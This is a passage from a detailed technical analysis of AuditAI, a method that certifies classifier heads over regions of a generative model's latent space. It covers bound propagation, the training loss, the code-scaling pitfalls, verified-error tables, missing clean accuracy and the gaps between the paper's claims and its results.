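However, the classifier makes no mistake anywhere in this wider range. h₁ is lowest when the head is turned fully one way, and h₂ when it is turned fully the other way. IBP combines the two minimums even though they can't occur together. As long as both units are positive, z₁ cancels out of their sum, which is 2z₂ = 2, and the true margin is exactly 1.

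At ε = 0.6, both ReLUs are certain to receive positive values, so CROWN, which uses linear bounds, treats them as linear, and the two z₁ terms cancel. CROWN-IBP gives the same answer, because IBP's intervals are exact for the first hidden layer and the backward pass is the same as CROWN's. At larger ε, one of the ReLUs may receive negative values, but CROWN's linear lower bound for it still has a slope of 1, so the proved margin remains 1.

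Certified training can also change the head so that plain IBP can prove the photograph. Suppose the hidden units respond to pose with strength a, so that h₁ = ReLU(z₂ + az₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂ − az₁). The original head has a = 1. While both units stay positive, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2aε, but the true margin doesn't depend on a. Training on the worst-case scores therefore pushes a towards zero. If a falls to 0.5, the bound at ε = 0.6 rises from −0.2 to 0.4 and the proof succeeds.

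The head gives the same answer for the photograph before and after this change, but it ignores pose differently. At first, two of its units responded strongly to pose in opposite directions. After training, they respond only weakly. Training with CROWN-IBP would put no such pressure on a, since its bound doesn't depend on a. It could increase the margin by raising the weights on z₂ instead.

### The training loss

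Bharadhwaj and colleagues want a latent space that people can interpret, that supports proofs over large regions and that works well for the classifier's task. Their training loss has a term for each aim:

L = L_task + γL_spec + δL_gen

The second and third terms have weights γ and δ. L_task is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the class scores f_d(e(x)).

L_spec, the worst-case term of certified training, is the cross-entropy loss on the worst scores that the bounds allow. In the worked example with IBP at ε = 0.6, the ordinary scores are 2 for "glasses" and 1 for "no glasses", while the worst-case scores are 0.8 and 1. L_task is therefore 0.31 and L_spec is 0.80. Reducing a to 0.5 lowers L_spec to 0.51 and does not change L_task.

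L_gen is the generative model's training objective, plus the inversion objective if the model is a GAN. It can also include terms that encourage disentanglement, meaning each coordinate controls one visible feature.

Without L_spec, training could produce an accurate head that is impossible to certify. In the worked example, L_task is the same whether a is 1 or 0.5, so ordinary training does not favor the head that IBP can verify.

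Without L_task, training could produce a head that ignores the image. A head that gives both classes the same score for every code has a worst-case loss of 0.69 at any ε, so at ε = 0.6 it has a lower L_spec than the working detector, whose loss is 0.80. With L_task included and γ = 1, the useless head's total loss is 1.39, which is higher than the detector's 1.11.

### Why the scale of the codes matters

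The paper describes L_gen as the term for interpretability, but it can also stop training from reducing the verified error without any real improvement. If L_gen is absent and training can change both the encoder and the task head, the encoder can multiply every code by ten while the head divides its first-layer weights by ten. The classifier then gives every photograph the same scores as before, but because ε hasn't changed, the latent region covers only a tenth of the variation it did before.

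In the worked example, the photograph's code becomes (2, 10), and the first hidden unit becomes ReLU(0.1z₁ + 0.1z₂). A pose range of ±0.6 now corresponds to ±0.06 on the old scale. IBP's bound on the margin rises from −0.2 to 0.88, so the test that failed now passes, even though the classifier is no more robust to a turned head. This change lowers L_spec, so gradient descent will tend towards it.

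Researchers working with text noticed this problem early. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) trains a model to withstand small changes to its word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. The model could make these changes insignificant by learning embeddings with a very large norm, so the paper normalises the embeddings. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) does the same, giving every entry a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

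Whether L_gen prevents rescaling depends on its form. In a VAE, the Kullback–Leibler term penalises codes far from the prior. With a standard normal prior and the variance of the code held at 1, a coordinate with mean 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty, and stretching the mean to 10 raises that to 50. With a GAN whose generator is fixed, a code ten times too long would generally produce the wrong picture, which the inversion objective penalises. A plain autoencoder does not prevent rescaling if its decoder is also being trained, because the decoder can divide its first-layer weights by ten, just as the task head does.

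Normalising the codes sets their scale but doesn't determine what each coordinate represents. An encoder could give the "pose" coordinate a variance of 1 and use it to record camera noise. The classifier could then safely ignore that coordinate, and a proof covering changes in it would succeed without establishing anything about turned heads. Ruling this out requires checking that changing the coordinate turns the head in the generator's images.

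The scale of the latent space also affects how to interpret a radius. The AuditAI experiments use a reference ε of 0.02 for ImageNet and 2.0 for chest X-rays. This does not mean that the X-ray region is visually a hundred times larger, because the two generators use different latent spaces.

### What the experiments trained

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method with three GAN designs. BigBiGAN learns an encoder together with its generator. PGGAN and StyleGAN have no encoder, so the researchers obtained one by GAN inversion.

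| Dataset | Generative model | Source of the encoder | Task | Change tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | BigBiGAN, pretrained | Part of the model | Recognise the object | Variation within a class |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | PGGAN | Inversion | Detect pneumonia, oedema or fracture | Variation within a class |
| FFHQ faces | StyleGAN | Inversion | Detect glasses | Pose, expression |
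| LSUN towers | StyleGAN | Inversion | Detect vegetation on the tower | Clouds, brightness |

For faces and towers, existing techniques identified the parts of the code that control each feature. The ImageNet tests are less specific because the ball of codes represents variation among images of the same class rather than a named change such as pose.

The task head was small in every case, with five fully connected layers and ReLU activations. The bounds came from CROWN-IBP, as implemented in the auto_LiRPA library. Training ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and the first five used only the ordinary loss. Each run took about eight hours for ImageNet and about seven for each of the other datasets, on a single V100 graphics processor with 32 GB of memory. These times don't include training the generators. The main experiments needed a new head for each value of ε, and the ImageNet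 results cover five values with four random seeds each, which comes to about 160 hours at eight hours per run.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues probably kept the encoder and generator fixed while they trained the task head, although the formula for the loss suggests that all three train together. BigBiGAN was already trained, and the other generators were trained separately before inversion produced their encoders. The paper then describes training "the downstream classifier from the latent space", which is the five-layer head. It gives no values for γ or δ and never states that the encoder's weights change along with the head's. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also write that they look for directions of change in pretrained GANs.

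In that case, L_gen is constant while the head trains, so it doesn't affect the head. The loss reduces to L_task + γL_spec, which is ordinary certified training on codes instead of images. Training can't rescale the codes. One encoder can also serve several classifiers, such as the three for chest X-rays. But certified training can improve only the head, so the experiments don't show whether L_spec would make the latent space itself easier to verify.

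With a fixed encoder, the head also has to work with codes designed for generating images. *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (2026) examines how this affects classification by comparing classifiers trained on original images, on latent codes, and on images rebuilt from those codes. The decoder builds each image from the code alone, so the code must contain all the information in the rebuilt image. If a classifier still does better on the rebuilt images, the code holds the information in a form that is hard to learn from. The paper calls this difference in performance the learnability gap.

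To get a stronger latent classifier, it uses distillation, which trains the classifier to match the scores of one that reads images. It also trains the classifier to cope with noisy codes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks as teachers for certified training. An AuditAI head could in principle learn from an image classifier while also training on worst-case bounds.

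Joint training would instead adapt the encoder's codes to the task. *Fraud is Not Just Rarity* (2025) trains a combined VAE and GAN on financial transactions, together with a small classifier that takes the mean of each two-dimensional code as input. The classification loss also updates the encoder, which encourages it to separate fraudulent from legitimate transactions. With simple classifier heads, the two groups still overlapped substantially, so joint training doesn't guarantee a well-organised latent space. The loss also has no worst-case term, which leaves open how joint training would affect verified error.

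### What the auditor needs from the designer

Sharing an encoder requires more cooperation than placing a generator in front of a finished classifier. The designer must give the auditor the weights of the task head. A company whose existing classifier reads pixels would also have to train a new classifier, and the proof would apply only to that one.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their method relaxes the clear separation between development and testing that a thorough audit needs. The designer trains the model on the same specifications that the auditor will check. The proof still holds, because the bounds are valid however the head was trained. The greater risk is that the designer also supplies the encoder, and so decides what counts as a change in pose and how large a change ε represents.

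An auditor could avoid this by choosing and publishing the encoder and generator, and asking designers to train only a task head. The experiments appear to be set up in a way that would allow this. All designers' classifiers would then be verified on the same latent regions, so the auditor could compare their verified errors directly. However, each designer would have to accept any accuracy lost by using someone else's codes.

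The paper also argues that the method reduces the need for a perfect generator, since the proof doesn't use the generator. This is true of the calculation, but how people interpret the calculation still depends on the generator. In their article for NVIDIA's developer site, Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that AuditAI is only as interpretable as its generative model.

### Later work

No later work through 2026 appears to have trained a model with all three terms of the AuditAI loss. Bharadhwaj's later paper *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (2022) considers how to check whether robots that learn are compatible with human preferences. Other researchers have used parts of the design, mostly for purposes other than proof.

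One such purpose is to explain a classifier's decisions. *Clarity* (2022) trains a classifier on the codes of a VAE and uses it to produce counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to receive a different label. These explanations are more realistic than those from a classifier trained on pixels. According to the paper, this is because pixel space contains large areas of unrealistic images between the classes, where a classifier can put its boundary almost anywhere, and the latent space compresses these areas. This suggests that a task head trained on codes has less room to place its boundary where realistic images wouldn't reveal it, but *Clarity* doesn't test this with proofs.

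Diffusion models are now an obvious alternative to the GANs of 2021. In a diffusion autoencoder, an encoder produces a short semantic code, which guides a decoder as it turns noise into an image over many steps. In *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025), linear classifiers predict the classes of CIFAR-10 photographs from such codes, and changing the codes alters visible attributes of the images. These are two of the properties that AuditAI requires of a latent space, but the paper includes no certified training.

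A shared encoder would be especially useful with a diffusion decoder, because AuditAI's proof would skip the decoder. If the decoder were placed in front of a classifier, the verifier would have to bound every step of image generation. However, the image depends on both the semantic code and the starting noise, which *DiffEx* (2025), a method that uses a diffusion autoencoder to explain classifiers, treats as two separate latent spaces. A region of semantic codes would therefore leave out any change that the model stores in the noise. *DiffEx* also combines the semantic code with the classifier's prediction and searches for meaningful directions. When it moves male faces towards the female class, lipstick appears, which suggests that the classifier relies on lipstick.

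*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models only to train the classifier. The classifier still takes pixels as input, but during adversarial training it learns to align its internal representation with that of a diffusion model. Combining this alignment with synthetic images from diffusion models improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The method gives no certificates because it relies on attacks instead of bounds.

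Recent work on certificates for semantic changes has mostly used designs other than a shared encoder. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal, 2023) uses the encoder of a generative model to define the set of inputs to verify. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) is part of the research on randomized smoothing.

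Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, also use smoothing, with a fixed generator in front of the classifiers. They study concept bottleneck models, which first predict features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then choose a class from those features. Like AuditAI's classifier, these models have an interpretable middle layer. The generator has its own concept layer, so the experiment can either add noise to a latent code or switch concepts on and off. The certificates cover a ball of codes in the first case and up to a set number of switched concepts in the second.

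On images from a generator trained on 200 bird species, the concept model changed its prediction more often than a standard classifier at every size of change tested. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference with five switched concepts remained statistically significant. On generated images for a simpler task with ten classes, both models were almost perfectly stable. The number of concepts that changed in the generator was a poor guide to whether the prediction would change, and the shift in the classifier's own concept layer was a better one.

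This difference can arise because the generator and the classifier represent the same image separately, so a change that is small in the generator's concepts may be large in the classifier's. With a shared encoder, the generator and the task head start from the same code, so a region has the same size for both. This holds only for the codes themselves, because encoding an image generated from a code may give a different code.

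## Verified error and clean accuracy in the shared-encoder experiments

In the AuditAI experiments, Bharadhwaj and colleagues measured verified error, which is how often a verifier fails to prove that a task head stays correct over a latent region. They report it for all four datasets but give no clean accuracy. The verified errors still limit how much accuracy the method can have lost, and recent work on certified training helps explain where such losses come from.

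### Verified error on the four datasets

For ImageNet, the specification requires the classifier to predict the correct class for every code in a ball around each test image. The table shows the average verified error over 100 classes and the errors for the best and worst classes.

| ImageNet | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
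| Best class | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Worst class | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

At the smallest radius, the heads are provably correct on 80% of test images, but at the reference radius of 0.02 this falls to 11%. Verified error rises unevenly, with a small step from 0.01 to 0.015 and a jump of 0.32 after that. Each radius has its own heads, so differences in training may explain part of the jump. At ε = 0.01, the head is provably correct on two thirds of the images in the best class but one third in the worst, which matters to a user who mainly needs one class.

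The other datasets have two-class tasks, and their radii are not comparable with those for ImageNet.

| Task and change tested | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, variation within a class | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.51 (ε = 4.0) |
| Oedema, variation within a class | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.55 (ε = 4.0) |
| Fracture, variation within a class | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.52 (ε = 4.0) |
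| Glasses, pose | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.53 (ε = 3.0) |
| Glasses, expression | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.56 (ε = 3.0) |
| Vegetation, clouds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.51 (ε = 3.0) |
| Vegetation, brightness | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.54 (ε = 3.0) |

The standard deviation over four random seeds is between 0.01 and 0.06. If an auditor required 95% accuracy, every test in this table would pass at ε = 0.5 and fail at ε = 1.0. The ImageNet heads would fail at every radius.

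In a two-class task, a verified error near 0.5 is about as bad as that of a head that ignores the image and always gives the more common answer. Such a head is wrong on at most half the test images and its answer never changes, so its verified error is at most 0.5 at any radius. At the largest radius, the verified error exceeds 0.5 in all seven tests. For ImageNet, the same kind of head would have a verified error of 0.99 if the 100 classes were equally common, so an error of 0.89 is poor but better than ignoring the image.

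The paper's text overstates the face results. It reports a verified error of up to 20% for variations more than 50% larger than the nominal value, which is ε = 2.0 for faces. In the table, the error of 0.20 is at ε = 1.0, half the nominal value. At ε = 3.0, which is 50% larger than the nominal value, the errors are 0.53 and 0.56. The description of the tower results contains the same mistake.

In an appendix, Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained the heads for faces and towers once, at ε = 1.0, and verified them at all five radii. The errors differed by no more than 0.04 from those of heads trained separately for each radius, which is within the variation between seeds. A developer could therefore reduce training computation by verifying one head at several radii.

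### The comparison with pixel-based training

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also trained a classifier on balls in pixel space, using the same algorithm, CROWN-IBP. To compare how much variation the two methods tolerate at equal verified error, they needed a common unit for pixel and latent radii.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues started from the pixel radius at which the pixel-based classifier had the chosen verified error. From this radius they computed bounds at what the paper calls the intermediate latent node, which gave a latent radius for the pixel-based method. In their NVIDIA article, they describe this as projecting the pixel bound into the latent space. They then divided each method's latent radius by the nominal value of the corresponding latent code.

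| Verified error | Pixel-based training | AuditAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.21% of nominal value | 20% of nominal value |
| 0.50 | 0.14% of nominal value | 12% of nominal value |

By this measure, AuditAI tolerates about 95 times as much variation at the higher error and 86 times as much at the lower one.

The calculation favours the pixel-based method in one respect, because bounds that pass through several layers usually overestimate how far a value can move. The pixel ball therefore probably changes the codes by less than 0.21%.

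Other features of the comparison favour AuditAI. The calculation measures both methods in latent variation, which is what AuditAI trains its heads to withstand. A pixel-based classifier also learns to withstand noise that barely changes the code, but the calculation doesn't count that robustness. Its bounds pass through the whole network, while AuditAI's pass through only five layers. Because the methods differ in both the kind of region and the number of layers, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The paper also doesn't describe the pixel-based network or give its pixel radius.

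Dividing by a nominal value is a questionable way to make the radii comparable. The paper does this because the nominal values of the codes differ, which suggests that the two radii belong to different latent spaces. Division corrects for a difference in scale, but not for a difference in zero point. For example, if a coordinate runs from 9 to 11, a radius of 0.2 is 2% of its typical value. If an equivalent encoder subtracted 10 from every code, typical values would be near zero, and the same radius would be a much larger percentage of them. Dividing by the coordinate's standard deviation would avoid this problem.

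The paper also compares the methods in the other direction, using the generator to translate AuditAI's latent regions into images. AuditAI's variations were 20% larger at a verified error of 0.88 and 17% larger at 0.50, measured by Euclidean distance between images. This reduces its advantage from a factor of about 90 to about 1.2.

The two results are compatible because a pixel ball includes changes in every direction, most of which hardly affect the latent code. AuditAI includes only changes that its generator can produce, and along these a moderate pixel distance can be a large latent distance. So AuditAI's regions reach about a fifth further from the original image, but only in those directions. The pixel-based proof covers every image within its smaller radius, including noisy ones that AuditAI's proof leaves out.

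The paper's introduction reports these results differently, claiming that AuditAI tolerates 20% larger latent variations at a "verified accuracy of 88%", equivalent to 25% larger variations in pixel space. In the experiments, 0.88 is the verified error, so the verified accuracy is 12%. The 20% latent figure is AuditAI's latent radius as a share of the nominal value, not its advantage over the pixel-based method, and the variations in pixel space are 20% larger instead of 25%. The NVIDIA article also claims about 20% larger latent variations. The introduction gives further increases of 22%, 19% and 24% for X-rays, towers and faces, but the paper describes no experiment that produced them. The figures in the experiments are more credible, because a verified error of 0.88 is close to the 0.89 for ImageNet at ε = 0.02.

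The meaning of "nominal" is also unclear. The main ImageNet results label ε = 0.02 as 100% of the nominal value, but the comparison lists nearly the same verified error at 20% of nominal. Both labels make sense if "nominal" means a reference radius of 0.02 in the main results and the typical size of a code, about 0.1, in the comparison. The main results also label ε = 0.05 as 200% of 0.02, but it is 250%.

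### Chest X-rays from a different dataset

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tested their X-ray classifiers on images from another dataset, training heads on CheXpert at ε = 1.0 and applying them to 5,000 images from NIH Chest X-rays. This test measures ordinary accuracy and involves no proofs. Precision is the share of positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds.

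| Condition | Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Pixel-based | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia | AuditAI | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Oedema | Pixel-based | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Oedema | AuditAI | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

AuditAI is ahead by four or five points on every measure. The reported uncertainties are three to five points, so this lead is modest evidence of a real advantage. The six comparisons are also not independent, because the three measures for each condition come from the same predictions.

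The paper suggests that AuditAI does better because new images are more likely to lie within its wider verified range, but it doesn't report how many of the 5,000 images did. Another possible reason is that the generative model was trained on all of CheXpert, while the classifiers were trained only on images with a definite positive or negative label for the condition. AuditAI's encoder may therefore have learned from X-rays that weren't used to train the pixel-based classifier. The paper also gives a single training radius, ε = 1.0, which isn't comparable between pixels and codes.

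Both classifiers in this test had certified training, so the test doesn't show how either compares with an ordinary one. Certified training could even have helped with accuracy on data from a new source. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retunes certified training methods and compares them under equal conditions, finds that it could improve such accuracy.

The precision figures also depend on how common the condition is. The table implies that about 40% of the NIH sample was positive for each condition. If only 5% of patients had pneumonia and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, AuditAI's precision would fall from 0.83 to about 0.26, so roughly three in four of its pneumonia predictions would be wrong.

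### What the missing clean accuracy leaves unknown

The NIH results are the only ordinary accuracies that Bharadhwaj and colleagues report for their classifiers. They give no clean accuracy for the AuditAI heads on their own test sets, for the same heads without certified training, or for an ordinary classifier that takes images as input, so we can't calculate how much accuracy a user would give up by choosing AuditAI.

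A head's clean error can't exceed its verified error at any radius. Every latent region contains the code of the original image, and the specification requires the true class throughout the region, so a misclassified image always counts towards the verified error.

This limit is informative for the easier tasks. The face and tower heads trained at ε = 1.0 had verified errors of 0.005 to 0.01 when tested at ε = 0.5, so their clean accuracy must be at least 99%. The X-ray heads trained at ε = 0.5 must be at least 96% accurate on CheXpert. The ImageNet heads must be at least 80% accurate at the smallest radius, but for those trained at ε = 0.02 the limit is only 11%, so their true accuracy could be almost anything above that.

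The result for glasses needs some caution because the paper describes the face dataset as unlabelled and doesn't explain where the glasses labels came from. If they came from another network or from the latent code itself, a head that takes codes as input might reproduce them more easily than labels assigned by a person.

Clean accuracy would also help to explain the high verified errors. A test image can count as an error for any of these reasons:

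- the head misclassifies the original image
- the head is right about the original but wrong somewhere in the region
- the head is right everywhere in the region, but the bounds are too loose to prove it

Each source of verified error needs a different remedy. In pixel-based certified training, misclassification is often the largest source. Kaulen and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network with 79.95% clean accuracy and 63.99% verified accuracy at ε = 2/255, so misclassification accounts for 20 of its 36 points of verified error. For a network trained with the same method on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it accounts for 60 of 70 points.

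Loose bounds can also raise verified error substantially. For an earlier CIFAR-10 network with 80.11% clean accuracy, Kaulen and colleagues list 51.35% of images as verified with CROWN and 63.24% with a complete verifier, so changing only the verifier reduced verified error by about 12 points. AuditAI used CROWN-IBP, and its five-layer heads are probably small enough for a complete verifier. Running one might reduce the reported errors without retraining, though the gain could be small. At ε = 8/255, the same change of verifier raised the share of images verified by less than one point for a network trained with the same method.

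Measuring the loss in accuracy would require three classifiers for each task: an ordinary one that takes images as input, a head that takes codes and is trained only on L_task, and the same head with certified training. Comparing the first two would show how much accuracy is lost by using codes, and comparing the last two would show how much is lost through certified training. The second classifier would have been easy to add, since training it only requires leaving out L_spec.

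### Accuracy lost in the code

A shared encoder can reduce accuracy even without certified training. If two images with different labels have the same code, the classifier head gives them the same scores and misclassifies at least one. Suppose an encoder doesn't encode hairline fractures and gives ten X-rays the same code, though three show a fracture. No head can classify more than seven of them correctly. Smaller regions and tighter bounds can't reduce this loss, because it doesn't depend on ε.

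Generative training may well discard such details, since a fracture that covers a few pixels has little effect on how realistic the X-ray looks. Detection of glasses or vegetation should be affected less because these features are large and the generator must reproduce them. The limits on clean error fit this expectation, since clean error is at most 1% for the face and tower heads trained at ε = 1.0. For ImageNet, where many classes differ only in fine detail, the limit allows a loss of up to 20 points.

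Bharadhwaj and colleagues come closest to testing this in the paper when they run an existing pneumonia classifier, trained on real X-rays, on 1,000 images sampled from their generator at each of four radii. The classifier's accuracy was 85% at ε = 0.5, 84% at 1.0, 81% at 1.5 and 75% at 2.0, which they take as a sign that the images are highly reliable.

This check tests the generator. The images were not encoded from real X-rays, so the result can't show what the encoder leaves out. The paper also doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on real images, so it is hard to tell how many of the errors come from the generator. A better test would be to encode real X-rays, rebuild them from their codes and run the same classifier on both versions. If accuracy were lower on the rebuilt images, either the code or the decoder would have lost information the task needs.

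A longer latent code might preserve more detail, and an invertible encoder loses none, but the classifier head could still have trouble extracting that detail, as in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*.

### Accuracy lost to loose bounds

Certified training can reduce accuracy further by restricting what the head can learn. The worst-case loss includes slack in the bounds as well as real error, so training favours networks with little slack, even if they classify less accurately. Researchers call this over-regularization.

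Suppose two hidden units respond equally to brightness, and the first also rises by 0.4 when a face has glasses. Their difference is 0.4 with glasses and 0 without, at any brightness, so a threshold of 0.2 separates the classes perfectly. If brightness can move each unit by up to 0.5, IBP treats the two movements as independent and allows the difference to vary by up to 1 in either direction. Verification then fails, and reducing the weights doesn't help because it also shrinks the 0.4 gap. Training will therefore push the classifier head towards a feature that changes less with brightness, even if that feature is a less reliable sign of glasses.

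*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) examines this effect by comparing IBP's bounds with the tightest possible boxes. Training with IBP brings the two closer together, more so for larger regions, and this acts as strong regularization. Wider networks improved the results of leading methods, but deeper ones did not. An AuditAI head might therefore benefit more from wider layers than from more layers.

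Tighter bounds, such as AuditAI's CROWN-IBP, can track some of the cancellation in the example. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) points out that tighter bounds certify more images when the network has had ordinary training, but that training on them often gives poorer results than training on IBP. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), this is because tighter bounds give a loss with jumps and many local minima, which is hard to minimize by gradient descent. That paper proposes smoothing the loss so that training can benefit from the tighter bounds.

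Most current methods still use IBP but rely on it less. SABR runs an attack to find a difficult point in the region, then propagates only a small box around that point. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of the loss at the attacked point and the IBP loss. Unlike the IBP loss alone, neither training loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't affect the validity of the final certificates.

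The 2026 comparison by Kaulen and colleagues lists two results for each method and benchmark, and the table shows the one with the higher clean accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by the share of test images with a proof.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40% / 55.54% | 52.59% / 35.09% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
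| CROWN-IBP | 76.78% / 59.86% | 55.11% / 33.77% | 32.38% / 20.71% |
| SABR | 81.96% / 64.11% | 56.06% / 34.26% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.95% / 63.99% | 55.29% / 34.49% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

These figures are somewhat too high because of tuning on the test set, but they show that SABR's clean accuracy drops 26 points on the same dataset when the radius increases from 2/255 to 8/255. None of that loss comes from a latent code, since these networks take whole images as input.

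Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy, even though it doesn't use loose bounds, so these bounds don't explain all of the loss either. However, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* notes that adversarially trained networks are significantly more accurate on clean images than certifiably robust ones. This difference better indicates how much clean accuracy is lost by making a network's robustness provable.

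The table also shows that the paradox of tighter bounds does not hold in every setting. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP beats IBP by more than four points on both measures, but at 8/255 it has higher clean accuracy and verifies fewer examples. On Tiny ImageNet, IBP is slightly ahead. Whether AuditAI uses the right bound may therefore depend on the size of its latent regions.

Training settings can matter as much as the choice of method. At a radius of 2/255, *CTBENCH* reported 67.60% clean accuracy and proofs for 57.11% of images with CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues found settings that raised these figures to 76.33% and 60.94%. Giving the ordinary loss more weight and moving to the worst-case loss more slowly helped both IBP and CROWN-IBP. *CTBENCH* similarly concludes that carefully reducing regularization is crucial, especially at large radii. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mention no search over training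 settings, so their heads may be less accurate than the method allows.

Two papers from 2026 use an adversarially trained teacher to recover accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* trains the certified network to match the teacher's features just before the final layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher's class probabilities instead. The network learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, while a separate IBP term keeps its robustness provable. In a like-for-like test, certified accuracy was up to 5.40 points higher than with feature matching. In both methods, teacher and student have the same architecture and take the same input. An AuditAI head trained with a whole-image teacher still couldn't use any detail that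 the encoder had discarded.

How closely an AuditAI head would follow these results is uncertain. Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond ℓ∞ balls in pixel space, and the AuditAI experiments used ℓ2 balls in latent space. The main networks Kaulen and colleagues tested are also convolutional and have seven layers. An AuditAI head is shallower, so looseness in the bounds has fewer layers over which to accumulate.

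## What a proof over latent codes says about images

AuditAI's verified errors come from proofs about codes, but anyone who uses a classifier wants to know how it treats images. For a task head f_d, an encoder e, a generator g and a latent region S, it is easy to confuse three claims:

- About codes: the head gives the same class for every code in S.
- About encoded images: the classifier f_d(e(x)) gives that class for every image x whose code e(x) lies in S.
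- About generated images: the classifier gives that class for every image g(z) that the generator produces from a code z in S.

Bounds through the classifier head prove that it gives the same class to every code in S. It therefore gives that class to every image x whose code e(x) lies in S, whichever encoder is used. The drawback is that nobody can picture this set of images. One can encode a photograph and check whether its code lies in S, but the limits of S don't show which head angles or lighting conditions the set includes.

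An auditor usually wants the claim to be about generated images, since those images are the evidence that S represents a turning head. But the classifier must encode an image g(z) before classifying it, so its classification head receives e(g(z)) instead of z. The certificate covers the image only if e(g(z)) also lies in S.

Suppose S is the interval from −1 to 1, and the image generated from the code 0.9 encodes to 1.3. The proof covers 0.9 but not 1.3, which is the code the head receives. If the head changes its answer at 1.2, the classifier gets this image wrong even though the certificate is valid. The certificate would still cover the image if it encoded to 0.7, so the encoder doesn't have to recover the original code exactly.

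One remedy is to verify a wider region. If no code in S moves by more than 0.4 in the round trip, a proof over the interval from −1.4 to 1.4 covers every image generated from S. Measuring how far a sample of codes moves gives a rough idea of how much to widen the region, but a guarantee needs a bound for every code in S. To prove that bound, the verifier would have to analyse the generator and the encoder together, which AuditAI was designed to avoid.

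The condition is much stricter for a test that varies only pose. The region has no width in the other coordinates, so a generated image falls outside it if any of them changes by even 0.001 in the round trip. Giving the region a little width in those coordinates would allow for such errors but loosen the bounds.

### Round trips in practice

Encoding and decoding are exact inverses in a normalizing flow by design, but not in a VAE. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) repeatedly encoded and decoded images of coloured digits with an ordinary VAE, and the images drifted from the original. They attribute this drift to the training objective, which constrains the encoder only on the training images. Even a VAE that optimized this objective perfectly could encode generated images inconsistently.

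In theory, the mismatch can disappear. A VAE models each image as its decoder's output plus random noise, and *Embrace the Gap* (2022) proves that the best possible encoder approaches the decoder's exact inverse as this noise shrinks to zero. A real encoder has limited capacity and finite training data, so it may be far from this ideal. During training, Cemgil and colleagues therefore also generate an image from a code, encode the image and penalise the distance between the two codes.

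Most of AuditAI's encoders come from GAN inversion, which tests the round trip from image to code and back to image. An encoder can pass that test and still fail the reverse one, from code to image and back to code. If the codes 0.9 and 1.3 both generate the same picture, the encoder can return only one of them, so it fails to recover the other. Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't report how far codes move in the reverse round trip, so their results establish the claim about encoded images but leave the claim about generated images open.

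### What AuditAI's theorem guarantees

The paper's only theorem, Theorem 1, states that for an image x, its code z₀ = e(x) and a region S of codes around z₀, the auditor "is guaranteed to be able to generate a proof for verifying whether" a linear specification on the head's scores holds throughout S. Bharadhwaj and colleagues present this as analogous to the guarantees for pixel perturbations. The calculation is analogous, but the theorem is a claim about codes. It doesn't mention the generator, and it uses the encoder only to locate the centre of S.

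The method in the proof may also give the auditor no answer, although the wording suggests that it always gives one. It relies on IBP, which can fail to prove a true specification, as it did for the glasses detector at ε = 0.6.

The appendix states this, but it says the verifier reports the specification as "not satisfied" in such cases. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified robustness by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), defines the output of a verifier that finds no proof as "unknown". In an audit, reporting "not satisfied" instead might require a designer to fix a model that has no fault. The theorem would be true as worded if the verifier were complete and had enough time.

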